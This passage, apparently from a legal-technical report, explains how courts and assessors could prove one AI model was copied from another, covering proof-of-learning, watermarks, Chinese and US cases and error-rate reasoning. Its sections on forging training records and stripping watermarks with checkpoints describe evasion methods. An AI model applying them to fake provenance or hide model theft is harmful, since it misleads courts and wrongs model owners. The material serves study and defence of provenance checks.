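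Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests a developer's training record by replaying it. The assessor first checks that the starting parameters look like random numbers of the stated kind or, if the developer started from an existing model, that this model has its own valid record. The assessor then loads a checkpoint, runs the recorded data through the training program and compares the result with the next checkpoint. That stage of training passes if the difference is small enough to be hardware error. Replay requires the data in its original order, along with settings such as the learning rate.

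The replay leads only to the claimant's own model. Liu and colleagues point out that the record can't connect this model to the suspect model if the thief has altered its copy, so the claimant also needs a parameter comparison or a watermark.

### How to forge a training record

A forger can exploit the allowance for hardware error. Suppose a model has one parameter and the assessor accepts differences of up to 0.001 between the replayed value and the recorded one. A thief has a stolen model with the value 0.470 and wants to claim to have trained it from a random start of 0.500. The thief writes down the checkpoints 0.500, 0.4992, 0.4984 and so on, and submits a training program with a learning rate of almost zero. Each replay leaves the parameter nearly unchanged, and the next checkpoint is only 0.0008 away, so every stage passes. After 38 stages the record reaches the stolen model. The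 thief must supply real training data with the record but does no real training.

Fang and colleagues broke proof-of-learning this way in 2023. A learning rate close to zero would make an assessor suspicious, but Chang and colleagues assume that the training program arrives as software that is hard to inspect.

They describe three other forgeries. In one, the thief trains normally but adds a penalty for being far from the stolen model, so the training arrives there much sooner than an honest run would. In another, it blends the random start and the stolen model in changing proportions:

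Mᵢ = (1 − aᵢ)M₁ + aᵢM

where M₁ is the random start, M is the stolen model, and aᵢ rises from 0 to 1. This costs almost nothing, but no real data would produce those checkpoints, so it works only if the assessor doesn't see the data. The last forgery runs backwards. The thief starts from the stolen model, trains it on wrongly labelled data towards the random start and then reverses the order of the checkpoints.

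The backward method also defeated a scheme that checks the checkpoints for six statistical properties so that developers need not reveal their data. Chang and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every five passes through the data and compared an honest record with a forged one. Five properties had the same value in both. The sixth, the largest distance between successive checkpoints, should be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forgery.

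Chang and colleagues propose another test that doesn't need the developer's data. It assumes that honest checkpoints contain more information about the training data than forged ones. For each record, the assessor creates a small set of artificial pictures and adjusts them until training on them moves the model along the recorded path, then trains new models on these pictures and measures how well they classify real ones. The assessor accepts as genuine the record whose pictures produce the most accurate models.

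Chang and colleagues compared honest records with seven forgeries, using three networks and two picture collections. With the largest sets of artificial pictures, the honest record always had the highest accuracy, between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes did better, and in the worst case the honest record had only 0.54 times the forgery's accuracy. The assessor therefore has to choose a suitable set size without knowing which record is honest. The test also only ranks the records submitted, so one would rank first even if all were forged. They warn that a wrong result could have serious legal consequences, and they have not tried the method on large language models.

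Dates would help here too, although Chang and colleagues leave them out of their analysis. All four forgeries start from the stolen model, so the thief can't make them until after the theft. If the owner commits to a hash of every checkpoint as training proceeds, the owner's record will have dates that the thief can't match. But this doesn't help if the thief stole an early checkpoint and continued the training, because most of the thief's record would then be genuine.

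### What a replay costs and reveals

The cost of a replay depends on how much of the training the assessor repeats. If a forger fakes one stage in ten and the assessor replays 30 stages at random, the chance of missing every fake is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. This assumes that a replay can detect a fake, which it can't if the forger used a near-zero learning rate. Replaying 1 per cent of GPT-3's training, which cost an estimated 12 million dollars, would cost about 120,000 dollars at the same prices.

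The developer also has to store the checkpoints. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, one checkpoint takes 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them take 14 terabytes. For an exact replay, the assessor also needs the running averages that most training programs keep for every parameter, and these make each checkpoint several times larger. A developer can save fewer checkpoints, but then each replayed stage takes longer and hardware errors have more time to build up.

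A full replay gives the assessor the training data, the programs and the settings, which may be trade secrets or contain personal information. Cryptographic proofs can show that the developer trained the model correctly without revealing the data, but Chang and colleagues say these proofs are practical only for simple models or small datasets.

Checkpoints can also help someone remove a watermark. Riaño and colleagues tested an attacker who had the checkpoint saved just before the owner embedded the mark. The attacker compared it with the released model and reset the 0.1 per cent of parameters that had changed most to their earlier values. The share of wrong bits in the mark rose from 11.9 to 25 per cent, with almost no loss of performance. When the attacker had only the public model the owner had started from, the share rose to 15.6 per cent. An owner who hands over checkpoints as evidence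 should therefore make sure the accused developer doesn't receive them.

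## What courts have required

A claimant must show both that a rival copied its model and that the copying broke a law. Legislators did not write trade secret, copyright or unfair competition law with model parameters in mind, and each applies to them differently. A claimant in Beijing has won a final judgment over copied parameters, while a prominent US suit between two AI developers failed before anyone had examined a model.

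### How far the law protects parameters

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its holder keeps confidential. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a claimant must show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means (Tishler, 2026, *XAI V. OpenAI*). The claimant must also prove that others could not readily have obtained the information legitimately. In 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a $40 million award to Comet Technologies against a competitor that had hired three of its engineers. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the competitor had to prove that the information was readily obtainable (National Law Review, *$40 Million Trade Secrets Award Vacated Due To Trial Court Error*).

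Trade secret law suits parameters that a developer keeps on its own servers, because they are valuable, outsiders can't see them, and the developer can show how it restricts access. Chinese rules already list algorithms, data and computer programs as technical information that can be a trade secret, and parameters would seem to count as data. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* ("Trade secret protection for AI innovation"; Wu 吴 and Zheng 郑, 2026), by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes a Shenzhen judgment that may also help developers who build on public models. The court protected a recommendation algorithm assembled entirely from published models, because its developer had tested thousands of alternatives before choosing and weighting the models.

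Publication ends trade secret protection. In a Beijing case, a company had collected 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech, and a competitor offered 200 of those hours for download. The appeal court found that the 200 hours were no longer secret because the company had already published them on its website. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases its parameters can't bring a trade secret claim when someone ignores the licence. The speech company still won 100,000 yuan in damages because the court held that ignoring its open-source terms was unfair competition.

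Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that a claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Parameters fit this test poorly, since it is doubtful that numbers computed by a training program express anything a person wrote. Courts also usually judge similarity by comparing the works side by side, and a thief can remove the visible resemblance by reordering and rescaling the parameters.

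Unfair competition law varies more between countries. Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, for example, is a general clause against dishonest business conduct. Courts can use it to protect something that is neither secret nor an authored work, as long as the claimant invested in it, gained a competitive advantage from it and lost some of that advantage through conduct that breaches business ethics. The clause suits parameters better than copyright does, but a developer can't easily tell in advance what it forbids.

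### The comic-effect case

On 15 June 2020 the Chinese video app Douyin added an effect that redraws a user's face as a comic character in real time. On 4 August Yiruike added a very similar "girl comic" effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin's owner sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, seeking more than 5 million yuan. A Beijing district court ruled for the owner on unfair competition, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025.

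In the case between Douyin and Yiruike, the judge had to decide whether Douyin had a legally protected interest in an AI model and whether Yiruike had used that model. The official report, supplied by the Beijing High People's Court, describes the ruling as the first final judgment in China to protect an AI model's structure and parameters. The report appears in *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases compiled by a Communist Party office in Beijing (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室).

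To show that it had an interest to protect, Douyin submitted records of the model's whole development, including the choice of drawing style, the training data, the building of the model and the repeated adjustments. Artists had drawn comic characters by hand to go with data from real people, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The court found that this investment had brought Douyin users and income, and that the model's structure and parameters were therefore a competitive interest under Article 2.

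To decide whether Yiruike had used the model, the court first considered access. Douyin's effect had been publicly available for seven weeks, and the court found that Yiruike could have obtained it. Technical experts then compared the two effects and found that the comic faces were very similar in overall style, small details and flaws. They also found a close match in the models' structure, resolution, activation functions (operations such as relu) and convolution-layer data. Convolution layers detect small patterns across a picture, and their filters hold many of an image model's parameters.

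The shared flaws are stronger evidence of copying than the shared style. Yiruike could have chosen to draw faces in the same style because Douyin's effect was popular, but a developer has no reason to imitate a defect.

Yiruike replied that another company had developed the effect for it independently. The judge told Yiruike that it had to prove this, but it never produced adequate records of the development process, training data or parameter tuning, and it did not show any substantial difference between the models. The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model directly, and that it must bear the consequences of the missing evidence. These findings appear in a Supreme People's Court summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

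The appeal court considered this unfair because Yiruike had avoided the cost of drawing the training pictures and training a model, then competed with Douyin for the same users. It upheld an award of 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. The total, about 220,000 dollars, was less than a third of what Douyin had asked for. The court protected the model under unfair competition law but not under copyright law.

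The judgment also covered more than derivation, since Douyin's development records and earlier launch supported its claim to have had the model first. Permission was hardly in dispute, because Yiruike denied using the model at all. If Yiruike had said it licensed the model from someone else, a match between the parameters would not have rebutted that defence.

The technical comparison is hard to evaluate from the official report, which describes the match in words, gives no percentage, and mentions no tests of unrelated models. Many image models share an activation function or a resolution, so those matches add little on their own. Matching convolution-layer numbers would be much stronger evidence. The court could also rely on Yiruike's failure to explain the match, which an assessor working only from the two files would not know about.

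According to the report's commentary, courts should not treat similarities as theft when they result from studying public technology or making lawful improvements.

### If the parameters had been disguised

If Yiruike had reordered and rescaled the filters in every layer, its effect would still have drawn exactly the same faces, flaws included, and the resolution and activation functions would have stayed the same. But the convolution-layer numbers would not have matched until the experts paired up corresponding filters.

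Without the numerical match, the court might well have reached the same result, since the likelihood of access, the 50-day gap, the shared flaws and the missing development records would all have been the same. But the defendant had to explain itself only because Douyin had first shown a strong similarity. To show that without the match, Douyin would have had to rely on outputs and on design choices that other developers also make.

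Another Chinese case suggests that courts will accept this kind of evidence. A company had developed software that recognises where a user's fingertip is pointing on a page, and it claimed its training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images as trade secrets. Its chief technology officer left and founded a competitor, and three of its core developers joined him. In less than two months the new company was supplying the same function for a learning tablet, while the original had taken 17 months to develop.

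Zhao and Jiang (2026) report in *Trade Secrets 2026* that the claimant could not get the competitor's source code, so China's Supreme People's Court compared what the two companies' products did. The competitor said it had started from open-source code. Wu and Zheng report that the court found this explanation inadequate because turning such code into a good model takes a great deal of training data, and the competitor could not prove where its data had come from. The court held the competitor and its staff jointly liable in 2025.

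In the fingertip case, the competitor's staff had worked for the claimant and had access to the code, so the secrets had an obvious route to the competitor. A disguised version of the Douyin case would lack such a route, because Yiruike's only proven access was through a public app.

The matching pictures could also have come from distillation. Yiruike could have run many selfies through Douyin's effect and trained a new model on the resulting comic faces, which could pass on Douyin's style and some of its flaws but none of its parameters. A court might still call this unfair because, like copying the model, it avoids paying artists to draw the training pictures. But the Beijing court found that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters, and matching pictures alone would not have supported that finding.

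### xAI v. OpenAI

Claimants face an earlier obstacle under American law. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI after eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI within a few months. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material. Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire code base to a personal cloud account. xAI also alleged that several of the departing employees had been in contact with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses xAI's Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026).

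OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage an American judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. On 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin decided they would not. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports.

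xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the stolen material, built it into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing it over. Under California law, merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. Some other American states let a claimant argue that a former employee will inevitably use the old employer's secrets in a similar new job, but California rejects that argument because it would in effect stop people from changing jobs.

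A court order that xAI won early on also weakened its case. The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its material had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started work there, Tishler notes, the court had no basis for inferring that OpenAI used anything he had taken.

The judge gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but on 9 March she refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). The revised complaint relied on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June the judge dismissed the case permanently. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed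 any secrets (The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026)).

xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September the judge refused to make xAI pay 1 million dollars of OpenAI's legal fees, because its allegations had fallen short without being "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports. xAI's separate suit against Li was still active in June.

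The case never reached the question of whether OpenAI's models contained anything of xAI's. American claimants can usually demand the other side's internal records only during discovery, after the suit has survived a request for dismissal, so a claimant may need some evidence of use before it can see the records that would prove it. Tishler writes that courts have so far declined to relax this requirement for AI cases.

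This requirement is particularly hard to meet for stolen code, because a training program determines how a developer computes the parameters but the parameters contain none of its code. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, argues that a claimant might need the defendant's internal systems, training data, parameters and development history to learn whether a particular file had influenced a model.

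A claimant whose parameter file was stolen is in a better position than xAI was. If customers can use the suspect model, the claimant can test it for mistakes shared with its own model, a watermark trained into that model, or traces of the order in which that model's training data was used, and attach the results to its complaint. These would not identify the thief, but they would support an allegation about the defendant's own product, which xAI's complaint lacked.

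### Proving use from the outside

Judges have accepted indirect evidence of use in other software cases. WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, sued after its former chief executive and a former head of hardware allegedly copied its source code and founded a competitor called AllRide. WeRide had no access to AllRide's code, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide showed in public ten weeks after the former employee's last day at WeRide.

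The expert also pointed to the position of AllRide's radar. It was at the front centre of the car's roof, as on WeRide's cars, while most competitors put it on the bumper or the mirror. WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. In 2019 a federal court in California ordered AllRide to stop using the technology while the case continued. The court was assessing how strong WeRide's claim looked before any trial.

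Fast development is a less reliable sign of theft for AI models, because a developer can legitimately start from somebody else's parameters. Suppose Birch, the newcomer that sells tax advice, hires an engineer from Alder and releases a comparable model ten weeks later. If Birch says it trained the model from random numbers with a small team and few processors, ten weeks may be implausibly short. If it says it fine-tuned a published model, ten weeks may be plenty. The assessor should ask Birch to name the starting model, then compare that model's parameters with those of Birch's model. Fast development suggests that Birch had a head start, but it doesn't show that the head start came from Alder.

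In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the design software company Autodesk alleged that products from its competitor ZWCAD had the same quirks and bugs as its own, and that these "could have been introduced only through the wholesale copying" of its code. The court refused to dismiss the trade secret claims. At that stage, the court took the allegation as true and did not decide whether ZWCAD had copied anything.

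China's Supreme People's Court used shared oddities as part of the proof in a dispute over industrial compressors. The accused companies' codes for their impellers (the rotating parts) followed the claimant's naming scheme, and the companies could not reasonably explain why. The court also had evidence that they had taken the claimant's design files years earlier. It ordered them to pay about 166 million yuan.

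Shared bugs are stronger evidence of copying in ordinary software than in AI models. Programmers working separately are unlikely to make the same obscure mistake, let alone dozens of them. But independent language models often make the same mistakes, so a claimant has to rely on ones that unrelated models rarely make, as Stemma does.

### Who should have to produce the records

The accused developer usually has the evidence that would settle the matter. It knows which parameters it started from, and it may have the logs and checkpoints to prove it. US patent law has a rule for a similar imbalance. The owner of a patent on a method of making a product, such as a chemical, may find a competitor selling the same product but be unable to enter the factory to see how it is made.

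Under 35 U.S.C. § 295, a court can presume that a competitor made its product with the patented method if there is a substantial likelihood that it did and the patent holder made a reasonable effort to find out which method the competitor used but failed. The competitor then has to prove that it made the product another way.

A similar rule for models might require Alder to produce a result that independent models almost never give, such as a very high match on rare mistakes. Alder would also have to show that it had tested Birch's service as far as it could and had asked for the parameters without success. The court would then presume that Birch's model derives from Alder's, and Birch could rebut this with its parameter file, training logs and checkpoints. The presumption should cover only derivation, so Alder would still have to prove that it had its model first and that Birch lacked permission.

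Mukherjee and Chang argue for a comparable shift in copyright law. If a court has found that a developer broke copyright law in training a model, they argue, courts should presume that later models built mainly from that model's outputs or parameters are tainted too. The later developers could rebut this by proving an independent and lawful origin, or by rebuilding the model. The proposal is meant to protect the people whose works went into the first model, so it would not directly help a developer like Alder. But its main justification also applies to Alder's situation, because a developer can easily document its own model's history, while an outsider often can't do so at all.

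Chinese trade secret law already works much like this. Once the claimant has shown access and substantial similarity, the defendant has to disprove infringement, which is why the fingertip company's missing data records mattered so much. In the United States, Section 295 applies only to patented processes. Mukherjee and Chang believe judges could adopt their rule under existing powers. Legislation would be safer, however, because a claimant can face a new trial if the trial judge puts the burden on the wrong party, as happened in the Comet case.

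One objection is that storing checkpoints, a minor expense for a large company, may be a burden for a university group. Developers also trained many existing models before they had any reason to keep such records, and a strict rule would punish poor record-keeping as if it were theft. A court could soften the rule by accepting less than a full history. To rebut a claim of copied parameters, a developer might need only to give a neutral assessor its parameter file, since comparing parameters takes far less computation than replaying the training. Rebutting a claim of distillation would be harder, because the assessor would need to know what data the developer used.

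The records could also expose the developer's secrets, and a rival could sue mainly to see them. Developers already resist much smaller disclosures. xAI is challenging a California law that requires AI companies to publish certain information about their training data, although the appeals judges appeared sceptical of the challenge at a hearing in November 2026 (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). A court could limit the risk by showing the records only to the assessor, who would report a conclusion to both parties.

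The most serious objection to the presumption is that claimants could use it to harass developers. Winning a case can be expensive, as it was for OpenAI, which failed to recover 1 million dollars in fees. A weak test could also trigger the presumption against an honest developer, as Sionic AI's comparison might have done to Upstage. Upstage could respond with logs and checkpoints, but a small developer that had kept none might have lost. A dishonest claimant could also trigger the presumption deliberately with crafted inputs.

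These objections are stronger against a low threshold than against the rule itself. A judge could require the claimant to test independent control models first and to pay for the assessment if it finds no match. If the claimant then produces strong evidence and the accused developer won't show even its parameters to a neutral expert, it is reasonable for the developer to bear the consequences, because otherwise a thief could win by refusing access.

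### Watermarks in court

Douyin's evidence was the resemblance between the two models and their pictures, and the American cases concerned source code and other confidential material. None of these cases was decided on a model watermark. It is unclear whether any court has yet ruled on one, so a claimant can't count on an established way to present one as evidence.

Of the evidence these courts considered, shared flaws are the most similar to a watermark. Anyone can check that a bug was already in a product sold before the alleged theft, but a watermark's key is secret, so a judge would have good reason to ask for a dated commitment to the key from before the alleged theft.

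## What an independent assessor would need

A judge who wants a neutral opinion on whether one model was derived from another has to decide who gives it, what that person may see and how much weight to give a match. Researchers usually develop their tests on models whose history they know, but in a dispute either side may mislead the assessor, and each wants to keep its parameters secret from the other.

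### What each party hands over

Suppose a court appoints an assessor in the dispute between Alder and Birch, the two companies that sell tax models. Alder hands over the parameter file it says Birch copied, the seed and starting model used to train it, and any dated commitments with the keys that open them. It also states how many competitors' models it has tested and how many keys it has registered. Birch hands over the disputed model's parameter file, its seed, the name of any model it started from, and the logs, checkpoints and licences it has kept.

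Both parties should submit their files before either sees the other's material. Otherwise Birch could wait to learn which public model Alder had built on and then claim the same ancestor, and Alder could reorder its own file to line up with Birch's. The assessor hashes every file on arrival to detect any later swap.

The assessor also has to check that Birch's file is the model its customers use. One way is to open an ordinary account, send the service a few hundred prompts and run the same prompts through the file. If the service reveals probabilities, they should match the file's apart from rounding. Birch may be running a quantised copy, so the assessor should ask for the exact version in use. Birch must not be able to recognise the account, or it could answer those prompts with a different model from the one its customers use.

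### Examining parameters without leaking them

The simplest safeguard is for the assessor to load both models' parameter files onto a computer with no network connection in a sealed room, run the tests there and take out only the written results. American litigants often inspect each other's source code in much this way. The computer is kept offline because a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which could be copied over a one-gigabit connection in about two minutes. Both companies still have to trust the people in the room.

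Secure hardware reduces that dependence on people. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read, then sign a statement identifying the program that ran. Alder and Birch could both inspect the comparison program, send encrypted files to the machine and receive only the result. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead, and researchers have extracted secrets from several such designs. A fixed program also can't investigate an odd result, such as a layer with unexplained extra units.

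Both arrangements can leak parameters through their results. Suppose Alder can submit any file and learn its cosine similarity to Birch's. If Alder submits a list with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, the result is Birch's parameter at that position divided by the magnitude of Birch's whole list. Repeating this for every position would reveal Birch's model up to a single scaling factor. The court should therefore fix the files and the number of runs, and release results to only a few digits.

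Birch could avoid handing over its file by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. It would commit to the file and prove that a watermark test on it gave a certain result. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so the method suits a test that adds up a few hundred thousand products better than one that runs a large model. The assessor would still have to establish that the committed file is the one Birch sells.

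### Settling the tests beforehand

Before opening either file, the assessor should write down which tests, program versions, thresholds and control models they will use. Someone who instead tries 20 independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match.

The overlap between two models' vocabularies can be given as a share of either one, and the percentages can differ. When Upstage defended Solar Open, it also answered a claim that it had reused another model's vocabulary. According to figures from Upstage reported by Digital Today, a Korean news site, Solar had 196,000 vocabulary items, the other model had about 150,000, and they shared about 80,000. Upstage gave the overlap as 41 per cent, which is the share of Solar's vocabulary. The share of the other model's vocabulary is 53 per cent. Upstage said that related models usually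 share more than 70 per cent, so both figures support its defence, but in a closer case the choice of share could decide the result.

An assessor has to test the accused developer's claims as well as the claimant's. Upstage, for example, argued that because the layer-normalisation parameters were only 0.0004 per cent of the model, the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. That doesn't follow, because the accusation had compared only the layer-normalisation parameters.

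For Alder and Birch, a reasonable plan would include a parameter comparison that withstands reordering, and the same comparison with every public model that either company might have built on. It would also include the watermark test if Alder committed to a key. The controls should include independent models that resemble Birch's in architecture, size and training data. The assessor should also make some copies of Alder's model, then fine-tune, prune, reorder and rescale them. If the test misses these copies, a negative result for Birch means little. A colleague can replace the file names with random codes so that the person reading the scores doesn't know which model is Birch's.

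### What a positive result is worth

Suppose one competitor in a hundred has copied Alder's model and there is no other evidence against Birch. Before the test, the odds that Birch's model is a copy are 1 to 99. The test detects 95 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of independent models.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 competitors' models are copies, and the test finds 95 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 independent models, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Only 95 of the 194 flagged models would be copies, so a flagged model would have about a 49 per cent chance of being one. With a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the test would flag about one independent model, and the chance would rise to 95/96, or about 99 per cent.

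The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is 95 in the weaker test and 9,500 in the stronger one. It measures the strength of the evidence, while the starting odds depend on facts outside the models. If an engineer had left Alder for Birch with a copy of the file, a court might start with even odds, and the weaker test would then raise the probability that the model was stolen to 99 per cent.

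The assessor should therefore report the ratio and leave the starting odds to the court. If both the assessor and the judge allowed for the engineer's move, it would be counted twice.

### How many control models it takes

To use the rule, the assessor has to know the test's false positive rate. If that rate is p, the chance that the test flags none of n independent control models is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the test flags none, setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

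If a test flags none of 300 clean control models, its false positive rate could still be 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 controls. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated 12 million dollars, so training 30,000 models of its size would cost 360 billion dollars. Smaller models would be cheaper, but a court would have to accept that they behave like the large ones.

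AWM produced no false alarms on 90 unrelated pairs, which puts an upper bound of 3.3 per cent, at best, on its false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 95 per cent and starting odds of 1 to 99, a positive result would guarantee only a 22 per cent probability that the suspect was derived from the original model. This worst-case figure ignores how far the suspect scored above the threshold. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5 per cent, so a score of 99 per cent is much more convincing than one of 3.8. But to convert a score into a probability, the assessor must assume how quickly high scores become rare among independent models, and 90 pairs can't confirm that assumption.

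### Why a random key needs fewer models

A watermark key fixed in advance avoids this limit because the randomness is in the key. If Alder drew its key at random before it could have seen Birch's model, the assessor can calculate the chance of a false match from the number of bits, regardless of how Birch trained the model.

The assessor can also check the calculation on Birch's file by testing 30,000 newly drawn keys, which act as controls in place of 30,000 models. If none matches, the same 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 0.01 per cent on the rate. For a mark like the one by Uchida and colleagues, the tests take about 4.4 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

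The calculation covers only coincidental matches. It doesn't account for a key that Alder fitted afterwards, a large stock of registered keys, a search for the ordering that gives the best match, or mistakes by the assessor. If staff mixed up two files in one assessment out of 1,000, the false positive rate of the whole procedure could be as high as 0.1 per cent, however unlikely a coincidental match was. The ratio would then be about 950, and starting odds of 1 to 99 would give a probability of 91 per cent. Having another team repeat the work from the sealed originals would reduce that risk more than using a longer key.

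### Combining tests that overlap

An assessor can multiply the false-match rates of several tests only if a false match on one makes a false match on the others no more likely. Under that condition, if two tests each wrongly flag 1 per cent of independent models, both will wrongly flag the same model in 0.01 per cent of cases. HuRef, SELF and AWM may not meet this condition, because all three examine the attention tables Q and K. Models from two companies that used the same public code and default seed could falsely match on all three.

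Suppose that both tests flag the same 90 per cent of copies, but that half of the independent models flagged by one are also flagged by the other. The joint false positive rate is then 0.5 per cent. Among the 10,000 competitors, both tests would flag 90 copies and about 50 independent models, so a model flagged by both has a probability of about 64 per cent of being a copy. Multiplying the two false positive rates, as if the tests' errors were independent, would have given 99 per cent.

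The assessor can measure the joint false positive rate by running all the tests on the same controls. If there are too few controls, it is safer to use the false positive rate of one test chosen beforehand and describe the other results without multiplying their rates. Dated training records add more evidence than another comparison of the same tables, because they can show whether the two companies began from the same seed.

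### What the report may conclude

If the match is strong, the assessor can write that the results are, say, at least 900 times as probable if Birch's parameters derive from Alder's or from a common source as if the two models had separate random starts. To rule out a common source, the assessor must compare the models with the public ancestor or find a mark in Birch's model that only Alder's version contained. The assessor should also test disguised copies that they made themselves, and the report should name the alterations after which the test still worked.

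If the test finds nothing, the assessor should report finding no evidence of copied parameters and give the test's detection rate. If the odds of copying were even beforehand, a negative result from a test that detects 95 per cent of copies still leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the parameters were copied. The assessor should also be able to answer "inconclusive", especially when the controls are poor or a party has withheld its file. A separate part of the report should use the dated records to address which model came first, and whether Birch had permission is for the court to decide.

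### When the assessor can only send queries

If the accused developer is abroad, or a court hasn't yet ordered it to produce anything, the assessor can still test for shared mistakes, committed trigger sets and traces of the claimant's training order, provided that the developer's service returns what each test needs. At the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Stemma, the likelihood ratio is about 88, so with starting odds of 1 to 99, a match gives a probability of about 47 per cent that the model derives from the claimant's. Such a result could help persuade a court to order disclosure of the parameter file, but it is too weak to settle the case by itself.

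A committed trigger set can give stronger evidence if the owner drew the secret answers at random, because the assessor can again calculate the probability of a coincidental match. No query test can tell copied parameters from distillation, and a failure to match doesn't clear the accused. The assessor should send the same questions to control models and save every answer with its date, because the operator can replace the model at any time.

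### Whether watermark evidence is ready for court

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the expert must show that the opinion probably rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider:

- whether anyone can test the method
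- whether other experts have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential error rate
- standards that control how experts use it
- its general acceptance among specialists

Some state courts rely mainly on general acceptance, and other countries have their own rules.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, applied these factors to text watermarks, which help a reader tell whether a model wrote a passage. The study didn't test whether one model was copied from another. It covered KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text, which all make a model favour certain words in a secret pattern.

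For each method, the researchers generated 30 marked texts, each 50 word fragments long. They had a small language model reword them up to 450 times and kept the versions that stayed close in meaning but changed enough of the wording. They also ran the detectors on reworded human texts that had never been marked.

| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected before rewording | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
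| Reworded versions of those texts still detected | 0 of 100 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 59 |
| Unmarked human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Readiness score, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

The score adds up twelve criteria worth up to five points each. Four are technical (repeatability, robustness, detectability and whether the result is a stable number), four are legal (reliability, peer review, known error rate and testability) and four are practical (accessibility, efficiency, documentation and independence). A method needs 40 points to count as conditionally ready. It must also have documented error rates, repeatable results, and a detection score that rises after tampering in fewer than 20 per cent of cases.

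All three methods passed the gates, and Unigram reached 40 points even though it detected only 5 of its 30 marked texts, and none of those 5 after rewording. Tamim and Khan conclude that a points system can hide that a method is useless. On the *Daubert* factors, they judged all three methods testable and peer-reviewed, but found no stable error rate and no controlling standards. They gave partial credit for acceptance because researchers use the methods but forensic examiners don't.

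The experiment was small. The 100 reworded KGW texts came from only nine originals, so they are not 100 separate confirmations. The texts were also very short, which makes detection hard. The KGW detector requires a count of favoured fragments four standard deviations above average. If half the vocabulary is on the favoured list, that means 40 of 50 fragments, but only 129 of 200. Longer passages would probably have given fewer misses, and Tamim and Khan recommend testing them.

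Missed marks and false alarms affect a positive result differently, but the researchers also treat them as parts of one unreliable error rate. KGW detected 30 per cent of marked texts, and the researchers put the upper limit of its false positive rate at 1.6 per cent. (The 3/n rule, a one-sided bound, gives 1.3 per cent.) Even with the higher figure, a detection is about 19 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one. SynthID-Text is much more dangerous for people who could be falsely accused, because it flagged 5.4 per cent of human texts, including a standard typing exercise, and shifting its threshold by 10 per cent changed 93.6 per cent of its verdicts.

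An operator can have another model reword every answer before the customer sees it, which can interfere with a watermark that an examiner reads from those answers. Rewording doesn't affect a watermark in a parameter file that a court has secured. An assessor testing a model can at least collect thousands of answers, whereas a court examining a disputed essay may have only that one text.

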